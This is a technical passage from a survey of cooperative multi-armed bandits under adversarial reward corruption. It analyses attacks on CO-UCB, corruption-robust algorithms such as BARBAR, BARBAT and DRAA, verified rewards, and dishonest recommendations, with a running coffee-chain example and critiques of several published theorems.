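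The proof adapts an argument that Shiliang Zuo developed for a single UCB learner. Take the last round in which agent 1 pulls arm 3, and let t be the number of rounds before it. Agent 2 has pulled arm 1 or arm 2 in every one of those rounds, so the group has pulled one of the two, call it arm i, at least t/2 times. Agent 1 chose arm 3, which means that arm 3 had a higher index than arm i. Write n₃ and nᵢ for the number of times the group has pulled each arm, and G₃ and Gᵢ for the total change the attacker has made to each arm's rewards. The attacker can have moved each average by at most G/n, and chance by at most β(n), the same allowance as in the attack on identical arms. The index comparison therefore requires

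G₃/n₃ + Gᵢ/nᵢ ≥ (true difference between i and 3) − bonus of arm 3 − β(n₃) − β(nᵢ)

If the attack succeeds, agent 1 pulls arm 3 in nearly all rounds. The counts n₃ and nᵢ then grow in proportion to t, and the three subtracted terms shrink towards zero, so the right-hand side stays above a positive constant. The total change G₃ + Gᵢ must therefore be of order t, and t is close to T. Zuo and colleagues work this out for rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a difference of at least 4 between arms 2 and 3. In that case, the left-hand side exceeds 1, and the attack cost is at least a fixed share of T.

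G₃ and Gᵢ include changes to both agents' rewards. The attack therefore requires too much corruption, even for an attacker who can tamper with every agent's rewards.

The attacker can still harm both agents with little manipulation if it gives up on arm 3. It can lower the rewards of arm 1 alone, and both agents will move to arm 2 and stay there. The attacker in this setting therefore aims to cause linear regret rather than to promote a single target arm.

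### Two agents that the attacker cannot mislead together

The second example shows that even this easier aim can require a linear attack cost. Agent 1 has arms 1 and 2, agent 2 has arms 2 and 3, and the attacker wants both to suffer linear regret. It would have to make agent 1 pull arm 2 instead of arm 1, and agent 2 pull arm 3 instead of arm 2. But whenever agent 1 pulls arm 2, the group receives a genuine reward for that arm, which has to look bad to agent 2. The linear cost then follows from applying the inequality above to arms 2 and 3 at agent 2's last pull of arm 3.

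The published proof assumes that both agents pull their inferior arms in almost every round, which is more than linear regret requires. The attacker also fails if it misleads the agents one after the other, each for half the rounds. If it starts with agent 2 by pushing down arm 2, agent 1 spends those rounds on arm 1, and after T/2 genuine rewards the attacker can no longer push arm 1 down with little corruption. If it starts with agent 1, the genuine rewards accumulate for arm 2 instead, and the attacker can no longer mislead agent 2 with little corruption.

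Two agents conflict in this way when one of them has no arms except its own best arm and the other agent's best arm. For a larger group, let S be the set of arms that the attacker wants to push down. The attack can work with little corruption only if every agent has at least one arm outside S. An agent whose arms are all in S must keep pulling some of them, and the genuine rewards from the arm it pulls most undo the attack on that arm.

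Checking agents two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose three shops sell the blends {A, B, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}, where A is the best blend, followed by B, C and D. An attacker can mislead any two of these shops at once. To mislead all three, however, the attacker has to lower the apparent quality of A, B and C, which leaves the first shop with no other blend to serve.

A comparable limit exists for a single learner that pulls a combination of arms in each round. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an attack on such a learner to be possible. The condition depends on the problem's reward distributions.

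### Choosing the agents to mislead

Zuo and colleagues assume at first that the attacker knows each agent's set of arms and the true ranking of all the arms. Their first algorithm groups the agents by best arm, since pushing down one arm affects every agent that prefers it. It then goes through the groups from largest to smallest, adding each group whose agents don't conflict with those already chosen. The algorithm returns a list of agents to mislead and the set S of their best arms.

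The five shops below show how this works. The blends A, B, C and D average 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Shop | Blends | Best blend | Best remaining blend if A looks bad | Loss per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A | B | 0.1 |
| 2 | A, C | A | C | 0.3 |
| 3 | A, B, D | A | B | 0.1 |
| 4 | B, C | B | B | 0 |
| 5 | B, D | B | B | 0 |

The algorithm takes shops 1, 2 and 3 first. It then considers shops 4 and 5, which prefer B. Pushing down both A and B would leave shop 1 with no other blend, so the algorithm rejects shops 4 and 5, and S contains only A.

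Shops 4 and 5 are protected because shop 1 doesn't stock C. If it did, the attacker could push down both A and B and mislead all five shops, raising their combined loss per round from 0.5 to 1.7. Adding an arm to one agent's set can thus make the rest of the group more vulnerable.

The algorithm also maximizes the number of agents misled, not the total damage to them. In the original table, pushing down B instead of A would mislead only shops 4 and 5, but they would lose 0.2 and 0.4 per customer, more in total than the three shops the algorithm picks would lose.

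Taking whole groups also helps the attacker because any agent that the algorithm leaves out has its best arm outside S. Such an agent keeps pulling that arm and rarely sends genuine rewards for the arms in S.

### Choosing the agents to tamper with

The second algorithm picks one agent for each arm in S, so the attacker alters the rewards of at most |S| agents and doesn't need to alter those of every agent it wants to mislead.

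The choice of agent matters because the attacker can lower an arm's average only when an agent under its control pulls that arm. A pull by any other agent brings in a genuine reward, which raises the average. Among the agents that prefer an arm, the algorithm therefore picks the one whose best arm outside S, its fallback, has the lowest mean. As the uncertainty bonus of the pushed-down arm grows, this agent is the first to prefer the arm again. The attacker then lowers the average once more, before the other agents would choose the arm.

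In the table, shops 1 and 3 fall back on B and shop 2 falls back on C, so the attacker tampers with shop 2. Blend A's index reaches 0.3 before it reaches 0.5, so shop 2 goes back to A while the other two still choose B. If the attacker controlled shop 1 instead, it could not alter shop 2's ratings when shop 2 went back to A. Those genuine ratings would raise A's average until shop 1 also returned to A, and only then could the attacker respond.

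The proof that this choice works compares the chosen agent only with others that have the same best arm. It misses any agent that prefers a different arm in S but also has arm k and a weaker fallback than the agent chosen for k. Such an agent can return to k first, and the attacker may not control it. The attack still works, because k's average cannot approach its true value without the chosen agent also returning to k. But the agents can pull k more often than the proof assumes, by a factor that does not depend on T.

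### The attack when the ranking is known

With S and the agents to tamper with in hand, the attacker follows a rule much like the one for identical arms. Whenever a chosen agent pulls an arm k in S, the attacker lowers that agent's reward until

pooled average of k ≤ the lowest value, over all arms outside S, of (pooled average − 2β) − Δ₀

where each arm's β depends on how often the group has pulled it. The arm outside S with the lowest value sets the ceiling, which makes the pushed-down arms look worse than every agent's fallback at once.

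This choice of ceiling can require very large reductions, because it may depend on an arm that the agents rarely pull, whose β stays large. In the table, only shops 3 and 5 sell D, and both prefer B. With c = 4, they would serve D about 144 times in 100,000 rounds, and with δ = 0.1 the allowance 2β for D would still be 0.45. With a margin of 0.05, the rule then requires an average of about −0.4 for A, which is below the scale's minimum of 0.

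An attacker could instead compare A with shop 2's fallback, C. If it held A's average at 0.05, well below C's 0.3, the UCB formula gives about 370 cups of A over the 100,000 rounds and a total change to the ratings of about 200. The three shops would lose about 50,000. Each change would also be modest, because after the early rounds only shop 2 goes back to A. The attacker then has to offset only shop 2's own rating, by about 0.55, and not the ratings of the whole group. (This calculation leaves out chance error and is not in the paper.)

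Zuo and colleagues bound the damage and the cost with probability at least 1 − δ, for c above 2 and T above a start-up time T₀. Let mₖ be the number of agents whose best arm is k, and let Δmin be the smallest gap between neighbouring arms in the ranking. The group's regret is at least

Δmin × the sum, over the arms k in S, of ( mₖ · T − 2c · log T / Δ₀² )

and the attack cost is at most the sum, over the arms k in S, of

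( c · log T / (2Δ₀²) ) × (difference between k and the worst arm + Δ₀) + T₀

plus a smaller term that grows roughly like √(log T). For fixed gaps, the cost is of order log T for each arm in S, whether that arm is the favourite of one agent or of fifty. A group is therefore cheapest to harm when many of its members share the same favourite.

T₀ is the time by which every chosen agent must have pulled its fallback often enough to be the first to return. It does not depend on T, but it can be long. It grows with c/Δ₀² times the number of arms in S that a chosen agent can pull. With c = 10 and a margin of 0.05, T₀ is about 43,000 rounds for one such arm, 91,000 for two and 142,000 for three.

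### When the attacker has to learn the ranking

The two selection algorithms require the attacker to know which arms are best. Learning this by watching the agents is slow, because UCB learners rarely pull inferior arms. Zuo and colleagues therefore add a learning stage in which the attacker makes the agents explore on its behalf.

In this stage, the attacker raises the rewards of the arms that the group has not yet pulled often enough, until their indices exceed those of all the others. The agents respond by pulling those arms. Once the group has pulled an arm L times, the attacker reverses its changes, so that the arm's recorded average is genuine again and the agents turn to the remaining arms. The number of pulls is

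L = 2 log(2K/δ) / Δmin²

rounded up, which is enough to rank all the arms correctly with probability 1 − δ. The attacker does not need to know the ranking in advance, but it does need to know Δmin, the smallest difference it has to detect. When every arm has L pulls, it selects the agents and starts the attack described above.

With 20 arms, δ = 0.1 and Δmin = 0.1, L is 1,199. The stage takes at most about 4,800 rounds if at least five of the agents under attack can pull each arm. If only one of them can pull some of the arms, the limit rises to about 24,000.

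The learning stage also requires much more access than the attack that follows. The attacker has to raise rewards at enough agents to cover all K arms, and the algorithm as published does so at every agent. Zuo and colleagues bound the additional cost by

( 4K · log T / (s · Δmin²) ) × (difference between the best and worst arms + β(1) + b)

where s is the smallest share of the group's M agents, counting only those under attack, that can reach any given arm, and b is an upper limit on the average rewards. They conclude that the total stays of order K log T if s is a constant. They also note that the attacker can always choose agents so that s is at least 1/M, but with s = 1/M the bound grows in proportion to the size of the group. The cost of misleading a group is therefore independent of M only if enough agents share each arm.

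The proof yields log(2K/δ) where the theorem has log T, so for a fixed failure probability, the part of the bound that comes from learning the ranking does not grow with time.

### The simulation

Zuo and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on CO-UCB in the same setting as their one-agent attack (20 agents, 20 arms, 100,000 rounds and ten repetitions), but gave each agent only five arms. They also raised c to 10, lowered the margin to 0.05 and kept the average rewards at least 0.1 apart. They compared five cases: no attack, the attack with a known ranking, the attack that learns the ranking first, and each attack without the algorithm that chooses which agents to mislead.

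The two full attacks caused the largest average regret. Without the selection step, average regret per round settled at lower constant values, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to only some of the agents having linear regret. The average attack cost tended towards zero in all the attacks, but it started higher for the attacker that had to learn the ranking.

The attacks did better in the simulation than the theorems can explain. For an arm that only one agent prefers, the term mₖ · T in the regret bound is 100,000 and the subtracted term is about 92,000, so the theorem guarantees almost no damage. For a chosen agent with three arms in S, T₀ exceeds the length of the experiment. The main term of the cost bound is about 93,000, or nearly 1 per round, for a single arm whose mean is 4 above the worst arm's. For the learning stage, the bound is about 4 million even if a quarter of the agents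 under attack can reach each arm. The simulation is better evidence than the bounds that the attack works over 100,000 rounds, but it covers only one kind of artificial problem.

The attacker also rarely has to choose between agents in this setting. If each agent's five arms are a random draw from the twenty, the agents have about seven different best arms. An agent causes a conflict only if all five of its arms are among those seven, which happens in fewer than one random draw in ten. In most draws, the first algorithm can select all twenty agents. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how well the algorithm chooses when agents do conflict.

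### A guarantee that does not hold

Zuo and colleagues claim in their Theorem 2 that the number of agents the first algorithm selects is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the number in the largest group without conflicts. The following example, which is not in the paper, shows that this is false.

Suppose a group of 100 agents has twelve arms, which are a, b1 to b10 and c, from highest to lowest average reward. Ten agents can each choose between a and a b arm, with a different b arm for each agent. The other 90 can each choose between a b arm and c, with nine agents for each b arm.

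The largest group is the ten agents that prefer a. The next largest groups have nine agents each, one group for each b arm. The algorithm takes the ten first, then considers the nine that prefer b1. To mislead them, the attacker must push down b1, but one of the ten agents already chosen has only a and b1, and the attacker is already pushing down a. This is the conflict in the second example of Zuo and colleagues. The same conflict arises for every other b arm, so the algorithm stops with ten agents.

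The attacker could instead leave a alone and push down all ten b arms. Each of the 90 agents would move to c. The other ten would keep pulling a, their best arm, and would rarely send genuine rewards for the b arms. All 90 misled agents keep an arm outside S, as the attack requires, and so do the other ten. The algorithm therefore finds 10 agents where 90 are possible, or 11% instead of the promised 63%. With n b arms and n − 1 agents for each, its share of the best result is 1/(n − 1), which approaches zero as n grows.

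The proof relies on a classic result about greedily selecting a fixed number of sets. Suppose the value of a collection never falls as sets are added and is submodular, meaning that adding a set to a collection never gains more than adding it to a part of that collection. Then picking the most valuable addition at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value. The difficulty is that this result assumes any sets can be combined, while in the attacker's problem some sets cannot go together.

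The value function in the proof is also not submodular when the attacker has to take or leave whole groups, as the algorithm does. Zuo and colleagues define the value of a collection as the largest number of agents in it without conflicts, and they argue that a set which conflicts with a small collection also conflicts with any larger one. But enlarging the collection can make it worthwhile to discard the set that caused the conflict. If the collection contains only the ten agents that prefer a, adding the nine that prefer b2 gains nothing, because the two groups conflict and ten is still the best available. If it contains those ten and the nine that prefer b1, the best is again ten, but adding the nine that prefer b2 raises it to 18, because the attacker can drop the ten and take both groups of nine. The gain is 0 for the smaller collection and 8 for the larger one, whereas submodularity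 requires the gain for the smaller collection to be at least as large.

No small change to the algorithm would restore the guarantee. Suppose every agent has two arms, and draw each arm as a point and each agent as a line between its two arms. The attacker may push down only a set of arms in which no two are joined by a line. Finding the largest such set is the maximum independent set problem, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists consider false. The attacker's problem includes this one, because any such drawing can be turned into an attack problem by adding a worst arm and, for each original point, the same large number of agents that have only that arm and the worst arm. The number of agents the attacker misleads is then almost exactly proportional to the number of original arms it pushes down.

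This matters little to an attacker when the problem is small. With 20 arms, the attacker can check all 1,048,576 possible sets of arms to push down and pick the best one. The attack works and its cost bound holds for any set S that leaves every agent another arm, so neither depends on Theorem 2. But the error removes the guarantee that a fast method will find nearly the largest group of victims when there are many arms and many conflicts. Jinhang Zuo, the first author, still listed the paper as a preprint on his *Publications* page in December 2025, and the page shows no later version that might correct the theorem.

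## A limited corruption budget and what it costs the group

Attacks on CO-UCB need little corruption because the agents rarely return to an arm that looks bad. Researchers who study corruption budgets look for learning rules without this weakness. The adversary may change any agent's reward in any round, up to a total budget C, and the learners know neither C nor which rewards are false. A rule counts as robust if corruption adds at most a fixed multiple of C to its regret.

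No rule can avoid that addition altogether. Suppose blend A averages 0.1 more than blend B, and the adversary lowers every rating of A by 0.1. The two blends then look the same, and the adversary can keep this up for C/0.1 cups. During that time the chain can only guess, so it serves B about half the time and loses about C/2 in total. Liu, Li and Li (2021) prove in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* that a group of any size must accept an expected total regret of at least order C if its algorithm is near-optimal without corruption.

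### How BARBAR makes early corruption fade

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, introduced BARBAR, a rule for a single learner that the later group algorithms adapt. The learner works in epochs whose length grows roughly fourfold each time. Within an epoch it picks arms at random with fixed probabilities. At the end it estimates each arm's gap from that epoch's rewards, and in the next epoch it pulls the arm about

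λ / (estimated gap)²

times. Here λ is a large number that grows very slowly with T. An arm that seems 0.5 worse than the best gets 4λ pulls, and an arm that seems 0.1 worse gets 100λ, because small differences take more samples to measure. After epoch m the estimated gap cannot fall below 2⁻ᵐ, so the learner does not commit heavily to an arm on the strength of a short early epoch.

BARBAR pulls every arm in every epoch, even the worst-looking one, so the learner can correct a mistaken estimate. It also computes its averages afresh each epoch, so a false reward affects later epochs only by distorting the pulls in the next one. Gupta and colleagues discount this leftover error by a factor of eight per epoch. Because epochs grow fourfold, the regret from a given amount of corruption halves each epoch, and its total stays within a constant multiple of the corruption.

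Random pulls also increase the corruption an adversary needs, because it has to choose its changes before the learner picks an arm. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the learner will pull arm A in about 100 of them. To lower A's average by 0.2, the adversary has to lower A's reward by 0.2 in all 10,000 rounds, which uses 2,000 of its corruption budget. If it could see each pull first, it would use only about 20.

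Gupta and colleagues bound BARBAR's regret by order K·C plus the usual logarithmic term, and they give an example in which the regret does reach order K·C. The factor K comes from the epoch lengths, which depend on the estimated gaps. With twenty arms, nineteen of them clearly worse than the best, the learner pulls the best arm almost every time in a late epoch, and the epoch is short. If an adversary hides the gap during this epoch, all twenty arms look equally good, so the learner makes the next epoch about eighty times as long and pulls every arm equally often. The resulting regret is about 76 times the corruption the adversary used.

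*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes the factor K by fixing the length of every epoch in advance. Its rule, BARBAT, pulls the arms that look worse as often as BARBAR does and gives all remaining rounds to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. In the example above, the adversary now has to hide the gap during an epoch that is twenty times as long, and the next epoch is only about four times as long as that. The learner therefore loses less than four times the amount of corruption the adversary uses. The arm receiving the extra pulls could still be a bad one, so BARBAT lowers the permitted chance of error in each successive epoch.

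BARBAR's robustness makes it learn slowly when nobody attacks. Its published constant is λ = 1,024 · ln(8K log₂T / δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For one coffee shop with two blends, a million customers and δ = 0.1, λ is about 8,260. The first three epochs take 347,000 customers, and the fourth would take another million. The estimated gap cannot fall below 1/8 during this time, so the shop serves A and B equally often throughout. It loses about 50,000 over the million customers, compared with about 280 in the rough calculation for the UCB rule. A smaller λ would work better in practice, but the proof would no longer cover it.

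### From one learner to a group

Liu and colleagues adapted BARBAR to M agents that share K arms, where M ≤ K. A leader divides the arms so that each agent tests about K/M of them, plus the arm that currently looks best. After each epoch, the agents send the leader their average rewards for these arms, and the leader decides how often to try each arm next. Total communication is of order K log T. The group's total regret is of order M·C plus K log²T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap.

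The factor M arises because a single agent may be the only one testing an arm. Suppose a chain has twenty shops and twenty blends, and only one shop tests blend B during a late epoch of n rounds. An adversary can make B look 0.2 better than it is by raising its ratings at that shop, which uses 0.2n of the corruption budget. B now looks best, so all twenty shops serve it for most of the next epoch, which lasts 4n rounds. If B is actually 0.1 worse than the best blend, the chain loses about 8n, or forty times the corruption used.

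If all twenty shops test B and the chain averages their results, the adversary has to change B's ratings in all of them, or make an equal total change in fewer. That takes 4n of corruption, and the chain loses only about twice as much. *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* uses this approach in its DRAA algorithm. Each agent samples all of its arms, all agents use the same fixed epoch lengths, and they broadcast their reward totals and pull probabilities at the end of each epoch. If all agents have the same arms, the corruption term in the group's total regret is of order C, which matches the lower bound. But the agents have to report many more numbers. With twenty shops and twenty blends, each epoch produces 400 totals, compared with about forty averages in the design by Liu and colleagues.

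DRAA also covers agents with different arms. Let M_min be the number of agents that share the least widely available arm. The corruption term is then of order (M/M_min)·C, so the factor M returns if even one blend is stocked by only one shop. To achieve this bound, DRAA estimates blend B's average separately at each shop and gives every shop's estimate equal weight. A shop that has nothing better than B pulls it thousands of times, while shops with A rarely try it. If the chain pooled all of B's ratings into one average, the first shop would dominate it, and the adversary could concentrate on that shop.

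The paper's bound for the simpler average is M·C, even when all agents have the same arms. But in that case all agents use the same pull probabilities, so the two averages are equal. The simpler average must therefore satisfy the better bound in this case too, and the extra factor of M comes from the paper's analysis.

DRAA's constants make its guarantee meaningful only for unrealistically long runs. With twenty arms, twenty agents, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.1, the first epoch alone would last more than 200 million rounds. The pseudocode also appears to contain an error. An agent treats an arm as good if the arm's estimate falls short of the best estimate by less than a threshold, which includes a fixed deduction of 3/128. After the first few epochs, the threshold is so far below zero that even the leading arm fails the test, and the rule leaves almost all of the pull probability unassigned.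 The algorithm can't be run as printed, probably because of a wrong constant.

Hu and Chen reach a corruption term of the same order with the multi-agent version of BARBAT. Each agent's regret is of order C/M plus the sum over the inferior arms of log²T/(M · gap), and the agents exchange only order M log T messages. The sum improves on DRAA's bound, which uses the smallest gap, Δ, for all K arms. If one inferior arm has a gap of 0.1 and eighteen have gaps of 0.5, the sum of 1/gap is 46, whereas K/Δ is 20/0.1 = 200.

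| Algorithm | Corruption term, whole group | Corruption term, each agent | Who tests an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | M·C | C on average | about one agent, apart from the current best arm |
| DRAA, identical arms | C | C/M on average | every agent |
| Multi-agent BARBAT | C | C/M | every agent |

The comparison depends on C having the same meaning throughout. In Liu and colleagues, the DRAA paper and Hu and colleagues, C is the sum, over every agent and round, of the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward. Hu and colleagues, two of whom developed BARBAT, also list its multi-agent bound under this definition. Tables in Hu and colleagues, and in Hu and Chen, list the M·C of Liu and colleagues beside C/M for the newer algorithms, as if both were per-agent regret. But M·C is for the group's total regret, which averages C per agent, so the newer algorithms improve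 the corruption term by a factor of M, not the M² that the tables suggest.

These results all assume that any agent can reach any other. Hu and colleagues' DeMABAR algorithm works on a network without that assumption and divides C by the size of the smallest neighbourhood instead of by M.

### What an attacker would have to spend

If corruption adds order C/M to each agent's regret, every agent can suffer linear regret only if C grows in proportion to M·T. The guarantee of Liu and colleagues stops ruling out linear regret once C is of order T, a budget M times smaller. In a chain of twenty shops with 100,000 customers each, an attacker who wants to hide the 0.1 difference between A and B for the whole period must lower A's rating by 0.1 in two million rounds, a total change of 200,000. Against plain CO-UCB, an attacker who controls the tablets in all twenty shops needs a total change of about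 55 to make the chain serve B almost everywhere. The total needed to hide the difference grows in proportion to T, while the total needed to attack CO-UCB is only of order K log T.

The comparison holds for an attacker that fixes its changes before the agents pick their arms. The random choices of BARBAR and its successors offer no protection against an attacker that sees each pull before choosing its changes, as in the papers by Jun and colleagues and by Zuo and colleagues.

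Suppose such an attacker sits between the rating tablets and the software in every shop. Whenever a customer rates A, the attacker lowers the rating so that A's recorded ratings average 0.4 instead of 0.6. The software receives the same data that honest customers would produce if A were worse than B, so a good learning rule rarely serves A. For a fixed gap, the robust algorithms serve order log²T cups of A. The attacker therefore changes order log²T ratings by 0.2 each, and the chain loses 0.1 on almost every customer.

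The same reasoning applies to any rule that learns quickly in every honest environment and does not know the attacker's budget. This does not contradict the theorems, because their definition of C counts changes to rewards that nobody collects. The attack therefore adds 0.2 to C per agent per round, for a total of 400,000 in the example.

Which attacker is realistic depends on how the tampering happens. The budget theorems describe fairly well a rival who pays people to visit the shops and rate A at 0, because the rival has to pay every visitor, including those who are served B. Someone who has broken into the rating software spends nothing when a shop serves B, and the robust algorithms would barely slow that person down.

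### Whether sharing raw rewards multiplies corruption

*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) claims that the same corruption can do up to M times as much damage depending on what the agents send one another. Each pull returns several scores, such as speed and reliability, which a fixed function combines into one number. With a single score, the model reduces to ordinary cooperative bandits. The adversary sees each pull before acting, and only changes to rewards that agents collect count towards C.

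Shi compares agents that broadcast every raw reward, agents that broadcast running totals, and agents that broadcast only the name of a recommended arm. The replication count of a reward is the number of separate averages that include it. Shi multiplies the adversary's change to each reward by its replication count, and the sum of these products is the effective corruption. When M agents receive every raw reward and each computes its own averages, the count is M and the effective corruption is M·C. When the agents add their running totals into one shared average, the count is 1 and the effective corruption is C. The count is also 1 when agents share only recommendations, because only the agent that received a reward uses it.

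Shi's main theorem bounds the group's regret by order √(KMT) plus the effective corruption, up to logarithmic factors. A second theorem shows that corruption can force agents that share raw rewards to incur regret of order M·C. In simulations with 20 arms, 5 to 20 agents and 10,000 rounds, Shi reports that regret rose with C about M times as steeply when agents shared raw rewards as when they shared totals.

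This difference does not come from the data. If every agent receives every reward once, each agent's average equals the shared average, because both are the same sum divided by the same count. Suppose the chain has served 10,000 cups of B, and the adversary has changed their ratings by a total of 100. The average moves by 0.01 whether the shops use one shared spreadsheet or twenty identical copies. Shops that apply the same rule to those averages and break ties the same way serve the same blends.

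The factor M enters in the lemma that limits how far corruption can move an average. Shi's proof bounds the weight of a reward in one agent's average, which is 1, by its total weight in all M averages, which is M. This raises the permitted error for B in the example from 0.01 to 0.2. Shi's rule adds the permitted error to the uncertainty bonus, which makes the shops far too cautious. With the correct allowance, the corruption part of the bonus drops below a gap of 0.1 after 1,000 cups of B, at a loss of 100, which equals C. With the inflated allowance, that takes 20,000 cups and a loss of 2,000, which equals M·C. Shops that follow the inflated rule do incur this extra loss, and it would produce the steep slope in the simulations. The chain could avoid it by dropping the unnecessary factor.

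The lower bound does not establish the penalty either. Its proof uses two arms whose averages differ by D, and an adversary that lowers the better arm's rewards until the two look alike. The adversary uses D of its budget, on average, each time an agent pulls the better arm. Shi sets D = C/(8T), which would cause a total loss of order M·C over the group's M·T pulls. But if half of those pulls are of the better arm, the adversary uses M·C/16, which exceeds its budget C when there are more than 16 agents. With 20 agents, 10,000 rounds and C = 100, it would use 125 on average. To stay within the budget for every M, D has to be of order C/(MT), and the argument then proves a loss of order C, the same as for shared totals.

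The two theorems also conflict. Agents that receive raw rewards can compute the running totals themselves and follow the same rule as agents that receive totals. Any guarantee for sharing running totals therefore also holds for sharing raw rewards, and no lower bound for raw sharing can exceed it.

Copies can do harm when agents count some rewards more often than others. If shops forward each other's reports, one shop's ratings might reach another by three routes. If the software counts them three times, a false rating has three times the weight of a genuine one that arrived once. This cannot happen in Shi's model, because every agent receives every reward exactly once.

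Another problem affects all three kinds of message, because Shi's rule widens each arm's confidence interval according to how much corruption that arm will receive over the whole run, which no agent can know in advance. Agents that knew only the total budget C would have to allow for C on every arm. Each of the K − 1 inferior arms could then add about C to the group's regret, so the corruption term would be of order K·C even if the agents shared totals. Agents that knew nothing about the budget would have no protection, since Shi's adversary sees each pull before choosing the corruption.

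### Whether recommendations can replace shared data

Shi also states that agents which exchange only recommendations reach the pooled learning rate with a corruption term of order C. The proof does not support the pooled rate. It sums the uncertainty bonuses over all pulls and assumes that every pull of an arm by any agent shrinks the bonus for the whole group. When agents share only recommendations, an agent's bonus shrinks only with its own pulls. The sum is then M·√(KT), which is what M agents would lose if each learned alone, instead of √(KMT). With M = 20 agents, K = 20 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, these are about 8,900 and 2,000 before constants. Shi's simulations are consistent with this, since sharing recommendations did worse than sharing totals when there was little corruption.

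Recommendations can still match pooled learning when a group divides the work, as in Vial and colleagues' scheme with honest members or a group whose leader explores for everyone. But many agents in these groups rely on tests that one or a few agents ran.

This reliance multiplies corruption. Suppose one shop tests both blends for the whole chain and announces the winner. An adversary that fixes its changes in advance can hide the 0.1 difference by lowering A's ratings in that shop alone, which uses 10,000 of its corruption budget over 100,000 rounds. If the shop then names B about half the time, all twenty shops lose reward, and the corruption term is of order M·C. If the shops shared all their raw ratings, the adversary would need 200,000. Recommendations are therefore more fragile than raw rewards in this example, the reverse of Shi's ranking.

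A chain could avoid both problems by voting. If every shop tests both blends itself and votes for the one it prefers, the result uses evidence from all twenty shops, and the adversary has to mislead about half of them. For small gaps, statistical theory suggests that a vote needs about 1.6 times as many ratings as a pooled average for the same accuracy. None of these papers analyses voting under a corruption budget. With many arms, the shops would also need to vote in rounds.

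### Verified rewards

When C is of order M·T, the adversary can make the best arm look like any other for the whole run, and no rule that relies on corrupted rewards can learn. Shi therefore lets the group verify a limited number of rewards. An agent decides whether to verify a reward before receiving it, and the adversary cannot change a verified reward. In the coffee chain, an inspector might stand at the counter and record the customer's rating before it enters the software.

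The agents keep separate averages of the verified rewards. For one score per pull, the margin of error for an arm with n verified rewards is

√( log(2KMT/δ) / (2n) )

and the agents commit to an arm for good once its average minus its margin is at least every other arm's average plus its margin. This must happen once every margin is at most a quarter of the smallest gap Δ, which requires about 8 · log(2KMT/δ) / Δ² verified rewards per arm. The number needed for the whole group is therefore of order K log(KMT) / Δ², and it does not depend on C. Shi proves that above this threshold the group's regret does not depend on C either.

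For the coffee chain, with two blends, a gap of 0.1, two million customers and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 14,600 verified ratings per blend, or 29,100 in total, which is about 1.5% of all ratings. If the shops verify from the start and split the work evenly, they finish in about 1,500 rounds and lose about 1,500 in reward by serving B during the test. With twenty blends and the same smallest gap, they would need about 328,000 verified ratings, or 16% of all ratings.

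The threshold does not depend on C because the group's final decision ignores unverified rewards. The agents run an ordinary experiment on clean data and then stop experimenting. Shi's result gives no benefit to a group that verifies somewhat less than the threshold, and the protocol does not use the many unverified rewards that the adversary left untouched. Shi describes the protocol as recommendation-only sharing with certificates attached, but the agents broadcast every verified reward in full so that all can compute the same averages. The speed of the experiment depends on this pooling of clean data.

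The number of checks also rises steeply as the arms become more alike. If two blends differ by 0.01, the chain would need about 2.9 million verified ratings, but it has only two million customers.

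## False arm recommendations and the shape of the network

When agents share only the names of arms, a dishonest agent can't send false reward data, but it can still recommend bad arms, and honest agents then waste pulls testing them. The resulting loss depends on how agents treat a member whose recommendations turn out to be bad, and on which agents can communicate with each other.

### How a group divides the arms

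*The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits* (Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2020) presents the recommendation scheme that later work tries to protect. Suppose a coffee chain has 25 honest shops and 100 blends. Each shop has four permanent blends and two guest slots for recommended ones. Together, the shops' permanent blends cover all 100.

The rounds are grouped into phases that grow longer. In the usual setting, phase j ends at round j², so phase 10 lasts 19 rounds and phase 300 lasts 599. During a phase, each shop applies the UCB rule to its six blends, using only its own ratings. At the end of the phase, it asks a random other shop for a recommendation, and that shop names the blend it served most often during the phase. If the asking shop does not already stock this blend, it replaces the guest blend it served less with the recommended one.

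Shops recommend the blend they served most because the UCB rule mostly picks the best blend once a phase is long enough to tell the blends apart. A run of 100,000 rounds contains 316 phases, and naming one of 100 blends takes seven bits, so each shop receives less than 300 bytes of recommendations in total.

The best blend, A, spreads from the shop that stocks it permanently. Once A is every shop's favourite, all recommendations are for A and the guest slots stop changing. Each shop then explores at most five inferior blends, its four permanent ones and one leftover guest, instead of the 99 it would explore alone. With n honest agents and no dishonest ones, each agent's regret is therefore of order (K/n) log T/Δ, plus a term that doesn't grow with T and covers the period before the best arm has spread. Chawla and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat this order, even if every agent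 sees all the others' pulls and rewards. *Asymptotic Optimality for Decentralised Bandits* (2021) also removes the leftover guest. Its agents refill both slots after every phase, one with the recommended arm and one with their own favourite, and eventually both slots hold the best arm.

All of this requires some honest agent to hold the best arm permanently. If none does, the group can drop that arm permanently and suffer linear regret. A fixed division of the arms is risky when some agents may be dishonest, because the best arm could be assigned to one of them. Vial and colleagues (2020) therefore suggest drawing each agent's permanent arms at random and making the sets somewhat larger than K/n. With four random blends per shop, there is a 36% chance that none of the 25 honest shops stocks A permanently. With twelve, the chance falls to 4%, but each shop then explores up to 13 inferior blends.

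### How a single dishonest agent cancels the gain

Vial and colleagues (2020) prove that one dishonest agent cancels the benefit of pooling, and in their proof that agent only has to recommend a random arm whenever another agent asks. Each of the n honest agents asks it in about one phase out of n, and each of the K arms comes up in one answer out of K on average. Over a long enough run, every inferior arm therefore keeps returning to every honest agent's guest slots.

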